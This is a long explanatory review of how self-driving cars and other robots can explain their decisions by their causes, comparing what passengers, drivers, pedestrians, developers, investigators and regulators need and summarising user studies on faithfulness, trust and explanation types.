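# Causal explanation of robot decisions for users, developers and regulators

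## What it means for a robot to explain a decision by its causes

An autonomous robot chooses its actions based on what its sensors record, and people often want to know why it made a particular choice. A passenger may ask why a self-driving car slowed, an engineer why it changed lanes, and an accident investigator why it did not stop. A causal explanation names the factors that, if changed, would have led the robot to act differently. Stakeholders, the people who must act on or judge such an explanation, may need quite different explanations of the same event.

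*Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, gives an example of how explanations can differ by audience. A car is driving off-road when heavy rain sets in, making its cameras less reliable for localisation (working out where the vehicle is). Microphones pick up a change in the road surface, a weather service confirms the rain, and the car switches its localisation from camera to radar and slows down. The driver hears that the car has slowed because of the heavy rain and slippery surface. A developer or auditor hears that localisation by camera fell 5%, so the vehicle switched to radar.

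The scene is a thought experiment, so the 5% is illustrative. The two sentences explain different decisions, one about speed and one about sensors, rather than the same decision at two levels of detail. The example doesn't establish whether the car slowed because the road was slippery, because its position had become less certain, or both. If only the uncertainty mattered, rain would still be a cause because it degraded the cameras, but the slippery surface would not, and the driver would have heard a plausible explanation that included a wrong cause. Someone would have to inspect the car's software to find out, and what they could learn from it would depend on how its makers built it.

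### From sensors to action

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the driving task into five steps. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception identifies objects and lanes in the data. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, planning chooses a safe path, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it.

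In a modular system, each step is a separate program that passes readable results to the next. An engineer who wants to know why a car with such a system braked can see from the messages that perception detected a pedestrian at the kerb, prediction placed her in the lane two seconds later, and planning selected a path that stopped short of her. As Kapse notes, this makes it easier to trace a fault to one module. But errors can also pass from one module to the next. If perception misreads a red traffic light as green, the planner will work correctly on false information, and "the light was green" will accurately describe the information it used. A passenger might accept that answer, but an investigator has to trace the error back to perception.

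The messages also omit most of the scene, since a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a class label. An explanation drawn from those messages cannot mention that a cyclist was looking over her shoulder, and it would be wrong to, because the planner never received that fact.

An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to actions. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989 that passed small images from a camera and a laser range finder through 29 hidden units and output a steering curvature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern path planner of this kind. It takes the image from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "left", generates candidate paths, scores each one, and selects the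 path with the lowest score. A person can inspect the inputs, the candidate paths and their scores, but the steps in between are arrays of numbers with no labels such as "pedestrian".

Some builders add outputs to these models, such as a map of occupied space or a caption. Gagvani and colleagues point out that these outputs show what one can extract from the model's internal state but do not identify the features the planner used to choose a path. For example, a caption may mention a stop sign that did not affect the planner's decision to brake.

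*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds*, a September 2026 paper on planning, argues that without language, these models offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. That seems too strong. Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, on their own planner. Groups of features corresponded to left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead. When the researchers strengthened or weakened single features, the planned path changed in predictable ways. They also varied the image, the route instruction and the past motion independently. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other two inputs, leaving about two thirds to the route and the car's own motion. The split depends on how widely the researchers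 varied each input, but it suggests that explanations citing only what was in view would be incomplete. These methods inspect a planner without using language, though the planner was deliberately simple and the results don't yet provide anything a passenger could use.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) use language as part of choosing an action. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)). Here x is the input (images, vehicle state and text instructions), F is a large model that processes images and language together, and H converts F's internal result into an action a, such as a series of waypoints. In an end-to-end VLA, one model does all of this. In a dual-system VLA, a slow language model produces guidance, sometimes as a written rationale, and a faster planner computes the path.

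Hu and colleagues call VLAs more interpretable than their predecessors, which produced no text. Many VLAs write a reasoning trace, a text that accompanies the action and is presented as the reasoning behind it. But the formula above does not require the action to depend on this text, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

Commercial vehicles do not all fit neatly into these types. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that modular designs still predominate on the road, partly because of open questions about explainability and safety assurance. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo now uses an end-to-end trained model to control its commercial fleet, and that Tesla and Wayve also use such models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The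 parts of the model exchange learned numerical codes and are trained together, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

A list of objects is very useful for explaining a decision, but it can omit the cause, because the numerical codes used alongside it may have contained the information that mattered. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but the lane itself may be clear to drive through. A signal from the language component can prompt the car to turn round. It would be hard to explain that turn using only the positions of objects and the free space between them.

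### Description, explanation and justification

Someone who says "the car slowed because of the rain" is claiming that the slowing depended on the rain. That commits them to a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different. In this case, the car would have kept its speed on a dry road, other things equal. Someone who says only "rain began and the car slowed" is describing the two events without claiming that one depended on the other.

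A justification gives reasons why a decision was good. For example, a car's decision to slow down on a wet road could be justified by the longer stopping distance. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, notes that a justification does not necessarily aim to describe how the decision was actually made. The argument from stopping distance would be just as sound if a software fault had slowed the car. A regulator may well want both the causes, to learn why the car slowed, and the justification, to judge whether it should have. An engineer looking for the fault does not need the justification.

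Justifications are appealing in themselves, which is one reason people are given them when they ask for causes. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), early AI programs only put their stored knowledge into words, which proved inadequate. Developers then added justifications, and researchers argued that these led to better adoption. According to the same review, relying on justifications too much can turn explanation into persuasion.

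Writers on autonomous driving do not always distinguish the cause of a decision from its defence. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information presented intelligibly as "a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome, and a reason can be either a cause or a defence. Gadd and colleagues want vehicles to explain, "almost justify", what they do. This ambiguity may be harmless when the explanation is meant to make a passenger comfortable, but it is not harmless after a collision.

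Omeiza and colleagues sort explanations into four types by the question that prompts them. They class answers to "what" questions as non-causal and the other three types as causal. The answers below apply their scheme to the car in the rain.

| Question | General form | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What are you doing? | The car is slowing down and locating itself by radar. |
| Why | Why did you do X? | It slowed because the surface is slippery. |
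| Why not (contrastive) | Why did you not do Y? | It did not stay with the cameras because their localisation had dropped by 5%. |
| What if (counterfactual) | What would you do if Z? | If the road were dry, it would return to its earlier speed. |

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", and the alternative determines which causes are relevant. Rain may explain why a car slowed rather than kept its speed, but not why it slowed rather than stopped. Explaining that would require a different cause, perhaps that the radar was still working well. When someone asks only "why?", the listener has to guess which comparison they have in mind. Yet only two of the twenty works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in 2021, both by Omeiza, offered contrastive explanations.

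A plain description of what a robot is doing can also be an explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* argues that whether a text explains something depends on what the listener already knows, the situation and the listener's purpose. A passenger learns little from "The car is locating itself by radar", but an engineer who knows that the cameras are the default will infer that something has gone wrong with them. The sentence doesn't state this, so the engineer's inference could be wrong.

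### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it reports the factors the decision actually depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged language-processing researchers to distinguish the two, which many had been conflating. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of how the program reached it. The worst case may be that the judge relies on an explanation that is convincing but false.

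Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) built CW-Net, a module that sits inside a learned motion planner and expresses the planner's workings in concepts such as "close to cyclist", and installed it in a real self-driving car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature* in September 2026, describes a test on a private track in which the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist. A separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close, because the planner was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The safety driver had assumed that the car stopped because it had detected the cyclist.

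The false explanation fitted every stop the driver had seen. It would have failed only when the driver used it to predict what the car would do, since a driver who believes that the planner detects cyclists has no reason to slow early or take the wheel. The reason for the stop lay outside the planner, so an account of the planner alone, however accurate, could not have included it. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues complained that most research on explainable AI dealt with single neurons or single networks, and that only a handful of papers dealt with whole systems of interacting parts.

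One common way to produce explanations in bulk is to train a text generator on explanations that people have written. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that this rewards plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Most of the public driving datasets that Omeiza and colleagues reviewed contain video of the road but no record of the vehicle's internal state, so a generator trained on them can learn what a person would say about a scene but has no access to what the car computed.

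Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Six years later, researchers have not settled on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

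### What SAX proposed and what it left open

An explanation like the one the driver hears in the rain takes several steps to produce. Someone has to establish what each stakeholder needs to know. The robot has to keep a record of the scene, for instance as a scene graph, whose nodes represent objects and whose edges represent the relations between them. Someone then has to use that record and the robot's software to work out which factors made the difference, put them into words that suit the listener, and check that the words still match the causes. Errors in the early steps affect all the later ones. If the record leaves out the wet surface, for example, nobody can work out later whether the surface mattered.

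Gadd and colleagues proposed to build much of this chain on one vehicle, a Jaguar Land Rover fitted with cameras, lidar, scanning radar and microphones in the wheel arches. "Sense" meant perceiving the road in conditions where ordinary sensors fail. "Assess" meant having the car estimate how well its own perception and navigation were working. The 5% in the rain example is such an estimate, and the developer's sentence depends on it. "Explain" meant drawing on both. The team planned to add road users, surfaces and weather to an existing graph-based record of scenes, all expressed in an ontology, a formal vocabulary from which a computer can draw inferences. They also promised a taxonomy of explanations to guide developers and regulators.

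Most of this work had not been done in 2020. The early results covered using radar to estimate the car's motion, locate it and interpret scenes. The authors, not a car, wrote the two sentences about rain. They also claimed, without evidence, that users demand explanations before they will trust a vehicle and that insurers will require explanations.

Their list of open issues included explanation for regulation, the evaluation of explanations, and levels of abstraction. Omeiza and Kunze later judged the existing rules too general to say what a self-driving car must explain to whom, in *2.8 Explainability*, practical guidance from the same project. They also reported that researchers in autonomous driving had mostly evaluated explanations through user studies, which can show whether people understand and trust an explanation. Testing whether an explanation is faithful to how the car made its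 decision requires other methods, such as changing an input and observing whether the behaviour changes.

Abstraction concerns how much detail to give, and to whom. The rain example has two levels of detail, one for the driver and one for the developer or auditor. Gadd and colleagues chose both levels before carrying out the study of stakeholders' requirements, which was first on their list of work on explanation.

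## What passengers, operators and bystanders need from an explanation

A passenger, a driver who may have to take over, and a pedestrian at a crossing all depend on a car's decisions, but they need explanations for different purposes. Most of what researchers know about these needs comes from studies in which people watched video clips or sat in simulators, where a misunderstanding could not hurt them.

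### What passengers ask

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let people choose their own questions. Seventeen American drivers each watched six 30-second clips filmed through a windscreen, and the researchers told them that the car was autonomous. Two clips showed ordinary driving, two near-crashes and two crashes. After each clip, participants typed questions to "the car", and a hidden researcher answered from expert notes on the clip.

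Passengers asked more than 300 questions. The largest group (23.9%) was about recovering after something had gone wrong, for example whether anyone was hurt or whether the car could have avoided the crash. Almost as many (23.3%) were about what self-driving cars can do and how they work in general. In 18.5% of the questions, passengers challenged a decision, and in another 18.5% they tried to check a guess about what had happened. The remaining 15.5% were about the situation, such as the speed limit. So passengers often wanted a fact or a plan rather than the causes of a decision.

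Participants seldom asked "why not" explicitly, but many of their challenges implied an alternative. "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" implies that waiting would have been better, and a system that sorted questions by their first word would miss this. Participants also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main question, and few or no questions about the uneventful clips.

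The clips actually showed human drivers. One was rummaging in the glove compartment just before she drove over a kerb. An autonomous car would fail in different ways and might prompt different questions. Participants also saw only the road ahead, so some asked about things a real passenger would have felt, such as whether another car had hit theirs.

### Which explanations help people understand

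Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, compared what, why, why-not and what-if explanations with 101 people in the UK, each of whom saw only one type. Participants studied 24 driving scenes, drawn as sequences of images with captions written as if by the car, and then took a quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions on scenes without captions. The questions asked who had broken a rule, what the car would do next, and which statement fitted the scene. Omeiza invented some road signs and made the traffic keep right, so British drivers could not rely on what they already knew. Participants also rated the explanations for qualities such as clarity and completeness.

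| Explanation | People | Mean quiz score (out of 30) | Mean rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

Someone guessing would score about 7.5. Readers of why-not captions scored significantly higher than readers of what or what-if captions. But the why captions got the best ratings, so a designer who relied only on ratings would have chosen a different caption type from one who tested what people had learned.

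Some of the why-not captions' advantage in collision scenes may come from extra information. Their template included why the car was in the right, why it had not reacted in time, and an emphatic statement of the road rule, while the why template included only the unexpected event and the rule that someone had broken. But why-not readers also did significantly better in scenes with emergency vehicles, where the two templates had the same elements, so contrast itself probably helps, at least when a car does something surprising such as giving up its right of way.

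The low score for what-if captions is weak evidence about counterfactuals in general, because these captions described the outcome of an action ("if we do this, that will happen"). Someone looking for causes needs to know what change in the scene would have led the car to decide differently, and the captions did not include this.

Letting people ask questions does not replace telling them what happened. In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues showed 83 people clips of six crashes or near-crashes. Each person got a written explanation, a chatbot that answered questions, both, or neither. The median score on a comprehension test was 65 for people with the written explanation, with or without the chatbot, compared with 58 for those with only the chatbot and 57 for those with neither. Only 42% of the chatbot-only group's questions were about the clip they had just seen, and people who have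 missed something may not know to ask about it. However, the researchers based the written explanation and the test on the same expert notes. The explanation contained many of the answers, so the higher scores may partly reflect recall.

### Drivers and remote operators

A driver who may have to take over has no time to study a caption. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

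Drivers who heard only the how message ("Car is braking") ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. For drivers who did not hear the how message, adding the why message made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that the how message alone encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, even for the steering, which was still the driver's job. But running over the road edge was the only one of six safety measures on which the groups differed significantly, and with six measures, one such difference could be due to chance.

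The drivers' feelings did not match how well they drove. Those who heard only the reason felt best, and those who heard both messages felt worst, perhaps because they had two things to take in at once. Koo and colleagues recommend both messages in safety-critical situations and the reason alone elsewhere. Every warning in their experiment concerned a hazard, so they did not test their advice for other situations. The message "Obstacle ahead" describes only the road, but a driver who knows that the car brakes for obstacles can infer why it is braking.

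People who supervise automation also need to know how certain it is. Omeiza's review describes experiments in which A. Kunze and colleagues displayed a car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat. The display helped operators adjust their trust and made them more aware of the situation. When the researchers moved the information to the edge of the operator's vision, workload fell and takeovers improved. In another study in the review, participants wanted a clear alert at the exact moment of handover.

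For remote supervision, Omeiza and Kunze propose that a vehicle continuously send its position error to an operations centre, with an alarm when the error grows too large. They do not describe a trial of this. An operator who receives the alarm can first order the car to park, then look for the cause.

### People outside the vehicle

Pedestrians and cyclists mostly need to know what a car is about to do. The studies in Omeiza's review tested external displays that show either status (the car is driving itself) or intent (it is about to yield). In a video-based laboratory study, Faas and colleagues found that pedestrians trusted cars with such displays more and stepped off the kerb sooner. A status display doesn't show whether the car will stop, and Faas and colleagues warned that using one alone can lead to too much trust.

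Some pedestrians may manage without a display. Moore and colleagues hid a car's driver so that the car looked empty, and every pedestrian crossed in front of it with only its motion as a guide. But a European study with a hidden driver found that people behaved differently. Wheelchair users in a design study cared most about visual cues and wanted them mainly in the street.

These experiments concerned status and intent, so they don't show whether bystanders ever benefit from hearing a cause. One plausible case is a driver behind a self-driving car. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a Waymo car that displays signals to the pedestrians in front of it and the drivers behind it. Pedestrians can read the signal as a promise to wait. A driver behind may not see anyone crossing, but learns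 from the signal why the car has stopped and so has less reason to overtake.

### Explaining a car by its purposes

A pedestrian who thinks "it is waiting for me" has explained the car by a purpose. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied how common such explanations are and how well people like them. They showed 54 Americans short overhead animations of a blue car, drawn from a set of 14. In one, the car passes a row of parked vehicles and brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. The participants answered four prompts about each animation:

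- Descriptive: describe what the car did.
- Teleological (by purpose): explain why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- Mechanistic: explain how the scenario influenced it.
- Counterfactual: describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

Another 382 people rated the answers to the last three prompts. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained wording that expressed a purpose, such as "waited to" or "in order to", even though the researchers had not asked for purposes. Half of the writers believed the car was self-driving and half heard only that it was a car, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings.

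Raters judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. Compared with counterfactual prompts, mechanistic prompts raised quality by an estimated 0.10 and purpose prompts by 0.09. These effects are small, and asking for a purpose did no better than asking for a mechanism. But in a separate analysis, explanations scored higher the more they seemed to address the car's goals or intentions, whatever prompt had produced them, and no other feature predicted quality as well. These results can both be true because 73% of the explanations mixed at least two modes of explanation. For example, a highly rated answer to the mechanistic prompt mentioned two pedestrians who influenced the car, then added that it had stopped to let them cross.

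The comparison may be unfair to counterfactuals. For the counterfactual prompt, people had to change the scenario but didn't have to explain anything. For the purpose prompt, they had to explain why the car acted as it did "over different actions", which is also a contrastive question. In an earlier experiment that Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, people preferred counterfactual explanations of a program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a car in traffic as an agent, but not a simple rule. The results may also differ because the alcohol program has one obvious quantity to change, while a traffic scene has dozens.

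All these ratings measure plausibility. No driving software controlled the car in the animations, so there were no software decisions for the explanations to describe faithfully. Nobody tested whether the better-rated explanations helped people predict what the car would do.

### Can a purpose be a cause?

Researchers differ on whether a purpose counts as a cause. In Omeiza's study, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle" counted as a non-causal "what" explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues treat goals as especially stable causes. For example, someone who intends to drive home will get there even if the usual road is closed, so the intention explains the arrival better than the route does.

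"It stopped to avoid the pedestrians" can be a causal claim if something in the car represents that aim at the time of the decision, such as a penalty that the planner assigns to paths passing close to a person. The collision itself cannot cause the stop, because it lies in the future and never happens if the car avoids it. An engineer can test the claim by removing the penalty, leaving the pedestrians where they are, and checking whether the car still stops.

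A counterfactual about a decision's consequences is easy to confuse with one about its causes. Gyevnar and colleagues offer "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" as a way to express the reason for stopping. The sentence would be just as true if a software fault had stopped the car. It justifies stopping, but it doesn't establish that the car stopped to avoid the pedestrians.

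Gyevnar and colleagues write that the car stopped because it computed that not stopping would be worse, which describes a planner that compares outcomes. A model trained to imitate human drivers may make no such comparison, in which case the purpose of stopping may belong only to its designers or to the drivers it learned from. For the self-driving car described earlier that stopped near cyclists, "to avoid hitting the cyclist" correctly explained what its emergency braking procedure did, but not what its planner did.

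Purpose language can also mislead people about who is responsible. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could draw attention away from the people who designed its car by describing the car as if it were a person with intentions.

### Detail and visible errors

A more specific explanation can be wrong in more ways. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, while a voice announced what the car had noticed and why it acted. In one ride the voice used vague terms, calling both bicycles and cars "vehicle", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign" without stating its colour. In the other two rides the wording was specific, and the researchers edited in mistakes such as "van" for a car or "cyclist" for a pedestrian. The car drove correctly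 throughout. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| Ride | Wrong announcements | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Concealed by the wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher in the ride with many errors than in the other two. People felt less safe in the specific ride with many errors than in the one with few. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but average felt safety was almost equal in the vague ride and the specific ride with few errors, and the difference was not significant. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors.

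One participant liked the vague wording because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But a car can correctly call a van a "vehicle" even if it is bad at telling vans from buses, so the wording that reassured this passenger was unlikely to be wrong. Others found the vague announcements hard to understand, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

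It seems reasonable that transparency, beyond some point, makes people more anxious, though Omeiza and colleagues call this a paradox. If a real car misidentified half of what it announced, its passengers would have good reason to worry, even after four minutes without an accident. The result supports improving the car's perception, and perhaps leaving out distinctions that don't affect the driving, but it is a poor argument for concealing errors that affect it.

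A wrong announcement can also have two causes. The car may have mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, or it may have recognised the pedestrian while the program that writes the explanations used the wrong word. Only the first error is a reason to doubt the driving, but a passenger can't tell which has happened.

Atakishiyev and colleagues asked 20 people to judge a language model's answers about five driving scenes. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as that the car was turning when it was going straight, and the model tended to accept it. Participants marked 97 of the 100 answers to these questions as wrong. Seventeen of the 20 then said that wrong answers would affect how safe they felt, but they were predicting their own reactions just after seeing a series of obvious mistakes.

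In both studies people could compare the explanation with the scene. Errors that fit the scene, like the safety driver's belief that the car had detected the cyclist, may do more harm because they cause no anxiety. The chatbot built by Molaei and colleagues raises a similar problem. It correctly answered 95% of questions about the clips, but only 61% of other questions in one group and 48% in the other. These other questions were mostly about autonomous cars in general, and participants had little means of checking the answers. The researchers did not measure what the wrong answers led participants to believe.

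### Trust and warranted trust

Omeiza and Kunze call explanations key for building trust, which they define as the attitude that a system will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* makes the common argument that people lose trust when a machine doesn't behave as they expect, and that a good explanation may limit the loss.

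The evidence that explanations improve trust or experience is mixed. Omeiza reviews a simulation study by Ha and colleagues in which explanations that attributed an action to its cause produced the highest trust when people perceived a high risk. The same review reports that Schneider and colleagues found explanations did not change how people experienced a simulated ride. In the braking experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers who heard the reason gave the car a higher score, which the researchers interpret as trust. They computed the score from four adjectives, including "dominant", so it is a rough measure at best.

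Omeiza's participants filled in trust questionnaires before and after studying the captions. Trust mostly declined. It did not differ significantly between types of explanation and was unrelated to quiz scores. Only the why-not group made more positive comments about trust afterwards than before. The study had no group without captions, so the captions may not have caused the decline. Some of the scenes showed collisions, and one participant remarked that an autonomous car should avoid them more often.

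That decline may have been an improvement. Trust is warranted when a system is as reliable as the person believes, and an explanation that raises trust in an unreliable car leaves the passenger worse off. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier research in which placebo explanations, which carry no information, had positive effects similar to real ones, so a rise in trust does not show that anyone has learned anything about the car.

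To find out whether explanations produce warranted trust, researchers would have to vary how well the car drives and see whether people who get explanations adjust their trust more accurately than people who don't. None of these experiments did that, although the simulator study with wrong announcements came close; its driving was equally good in every ride. Gyevnar and colleagues did ask raters whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to, but their answers measure only whether they felt able to judge. The type of prompt hardly affected those answers.

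Prediction is probably a better measure than trust for now, because someone who can predict what a car will do is less likely to rely on it at the wrong moment. In Omeiza's quiz, people who read why-not captions predicted the car's next action best. Their trust did not rise significantly, so asking about trust alone would have missed the benefit.

### Content, amount, timing and contrast

The evidence favours telling passengers which object or event changed the car's behaviour, and which road rule applied, if any. The explanation can also include a purpose if the planner actually represents it. After a crash, people ask about injuries, damage and what happens next, and an explanation of the braking can come later. A driver who shares control should hear a reason along with any announcement of what the car is doing. Pedestrians need to know what the car is about to do.

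A short explanation by default, with the option to ask for more, suits drivers who were uncomfortable hearing two messages at once and still allows for the many follow-up questions. Its wording should be no more specific than what the car can reliably perceive. Saying "vehicle" is honest when the car cannot tell a van from a bus, but misleading if a designer chose the word to hide frequent mistakes.

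All 20 participants in the questionnaire by Atakishiyev and colleagues wanted the explanation before the manoeuvre, though "after" was the only other option. Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper also suggest that people prefer explanations beforehand, and that they want them in risky situations rather than continuously. One of those studies took place on a real road. It is still unclear how many seconds of warning a passenger needs.

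The evidence for contrastive explanations comes mainly from one quiz with about 25 people per group, with some support from the alternatives implied in passengers' questions. They are still the best-supported choice when a car has done something unexpected. If the question doesn't make the alternative clear, the system can ask which one the person means.

These recommendations come from small samples, mostly in the United States and Britain, and from studies of driving, which nearly every participant already understood. Gyevnar and colleagues expect that preferences may differ in less familiar settings such as warehouse management. Someone who has never done a warehouse robot's job may not know which alternatives the robot had, and could need a fuller explanation than a passenger who knows how to drive.

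## What developers, investigators and regulators need from an explanation

Long after a self-driving car makes a decision, a developer may have to find the part to repair, an investigator to establish why someone was hurt, and a regulator to decide whether cars of that type may use the road. They have more time than a passenger and can use evidence a passenger would not understand, but their mistakes can affect every car in a fleet.

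Omeiza and colleagues divide stakeholders into three classes. Class A contains end-users and the public: passengers, people who may do some of the driving, pedestrians and other road users. Class B contains the developers who write a car's software and the technicians who repair it. Class C contains the regulators who set the rules, the auditors who check that companies follow them, accident investigators and insurers.

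People in class C need answers to very different questions. An insurer may only need to know whether the car or a person was driving. An investigator needs to know why the car hit someone, and a regulator needs to know how often that is likely to happen. Researchers have done little to find out what these people want. Ten of the twenty works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in 2021 were relevant to class C, but eight of those ten relied on the researchers' own ideas of a good explanation, without studying users.

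### Which component to repair

Suppose a car brakes late for a pedestrian. In a modular system, perception may have detected her late, prediction may have expected her to wait, the planner may have accepted too small a gap, or the brakes may have responded slowly. "The car braked because a pedestrian stepped out" is true in all four cases, so it doesn't help a developer find the fault. The developer needs to know which component went wrong first and whether the same thing happens with other pedestrians, because a change that corrects one recorded scene may not correct others.

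Engineers find it hard to specify explanations in advance. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed six engineers and two researchers at Daimler Truck. The participants worked on Active Side Guard Assist, which detects people beside a truck, and thought aloud as they used nine standard methods for collecting, writing and checking requirements.

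The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. When they brainstormed, they drifted towards familiar system properties and paid little attention to explanation. Those who wrote requirements as structured sentences did not know how to make them measurable. Diagrams of how people use the system left explanations out or oversimplified them. Graphs of competing goals showed the trade-offs but were hard to manage.

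These problems continued into the checking stage. Participants often discussed whether a requirement was clearly worded rather than whether the explanation would help anyone understand or decide something. Those who compared the requirements with the law struggled with its abstract terms, and no lawyer took part. They also found that transparency could conflict with confidentiality.

These early results come from one company and do not include counts of how often each problem arose. The feature assists a driver rather than replacing one, and nobody in the study had to diagnose a fault using an explanation. But the difficulty is easy to recognise in a requirement such as "The system shall explain its warnings", which gives a tester nothing to measure. A tester could check a requirement such as "from the stored data, a technician can tell within ten minutes whether the system missed the cyclist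 or detected her and failed to warn". Writing such a requirement means deciding who will use the explanation and for what.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues studied specialists directly in *How Experts Explain Motion Planner Output* (2021). A motion planner may return a strange path, leaving its designer unsure whether a better one existed, or it may find no path at all. If it finds none, the goal may be unreachable or the search may have stopped too soon, and the designer needs to change the search only if it stopped too soon. The researchers used the experts' answers to build a taxonomy of what planners need to explain and of the procedures for arriving at an explanation. Experts often can't tell the reason from the planner's output alone and have to investigate further.

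### What caused an accident

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, uses a hypothetical case called the Molly problem. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl, Molly, as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that a later explanation of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would give investigators clues to the cause.

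If a program writes this explanation from the car's records, the investigator should have the records too, since the program may have left out or misread something.

Winfield and Jirotka proposed a recorder for this purpose in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store time-stamped data from a robot's sensors and relevant data about its internal state. The internal data matter most for explanation, because an outside camera could capture much of the rest. In the Molly problem, an investigator could use such data to help explain a modular car's decisions.

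| Recorded data | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Camera, radar and lidar data | Whether Molly was visible to the sensors, and from when |
| Detected objects, with positions and confidence | Whether the car recognised her as a pedestrian |
| Predicted movements | Whether it expected her to stop at the kerb |
| Candidate paths and their scores | Whether it considered a safer path and rejected it |
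| Commands and measured motion | Whether the brakes did what the planner ordered |
| Software version and settings | Whether someone can run the same decision again |

Even a complete log gives only the order of events. If it shows that the car classed Molly as a cyclist and then failed to brake, the misclassification may have caused the failure or made no difference. To find out, an investigator can rerun the same software with the class corrected and see whether the car brakes, which is why the last row matters. Later methods for finding causes build on this kind of test.

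An end-to-end policy may produce none of the data in the second and third rows. The investigator can still replay the sensor data but has no readable steps to check. In October 2026, Japan raised this problem in a paper to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan listed limited visibility into decisions, difficulty reproducing them, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to these systems, and only then consider amendments.

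Developers can also design the robot so that its main decisions are easy to record. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. A central program holds explicit beliefs ("there is an obstacle ahead") and chooses among prewritten plans, while learned models handle narrower tasks such as recognising objects. All information passes through the central program or reaches it at the same time as the other parts. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the program can report the obstacle, the rule against collisions and the change of plan, and show an image for the operator to check.

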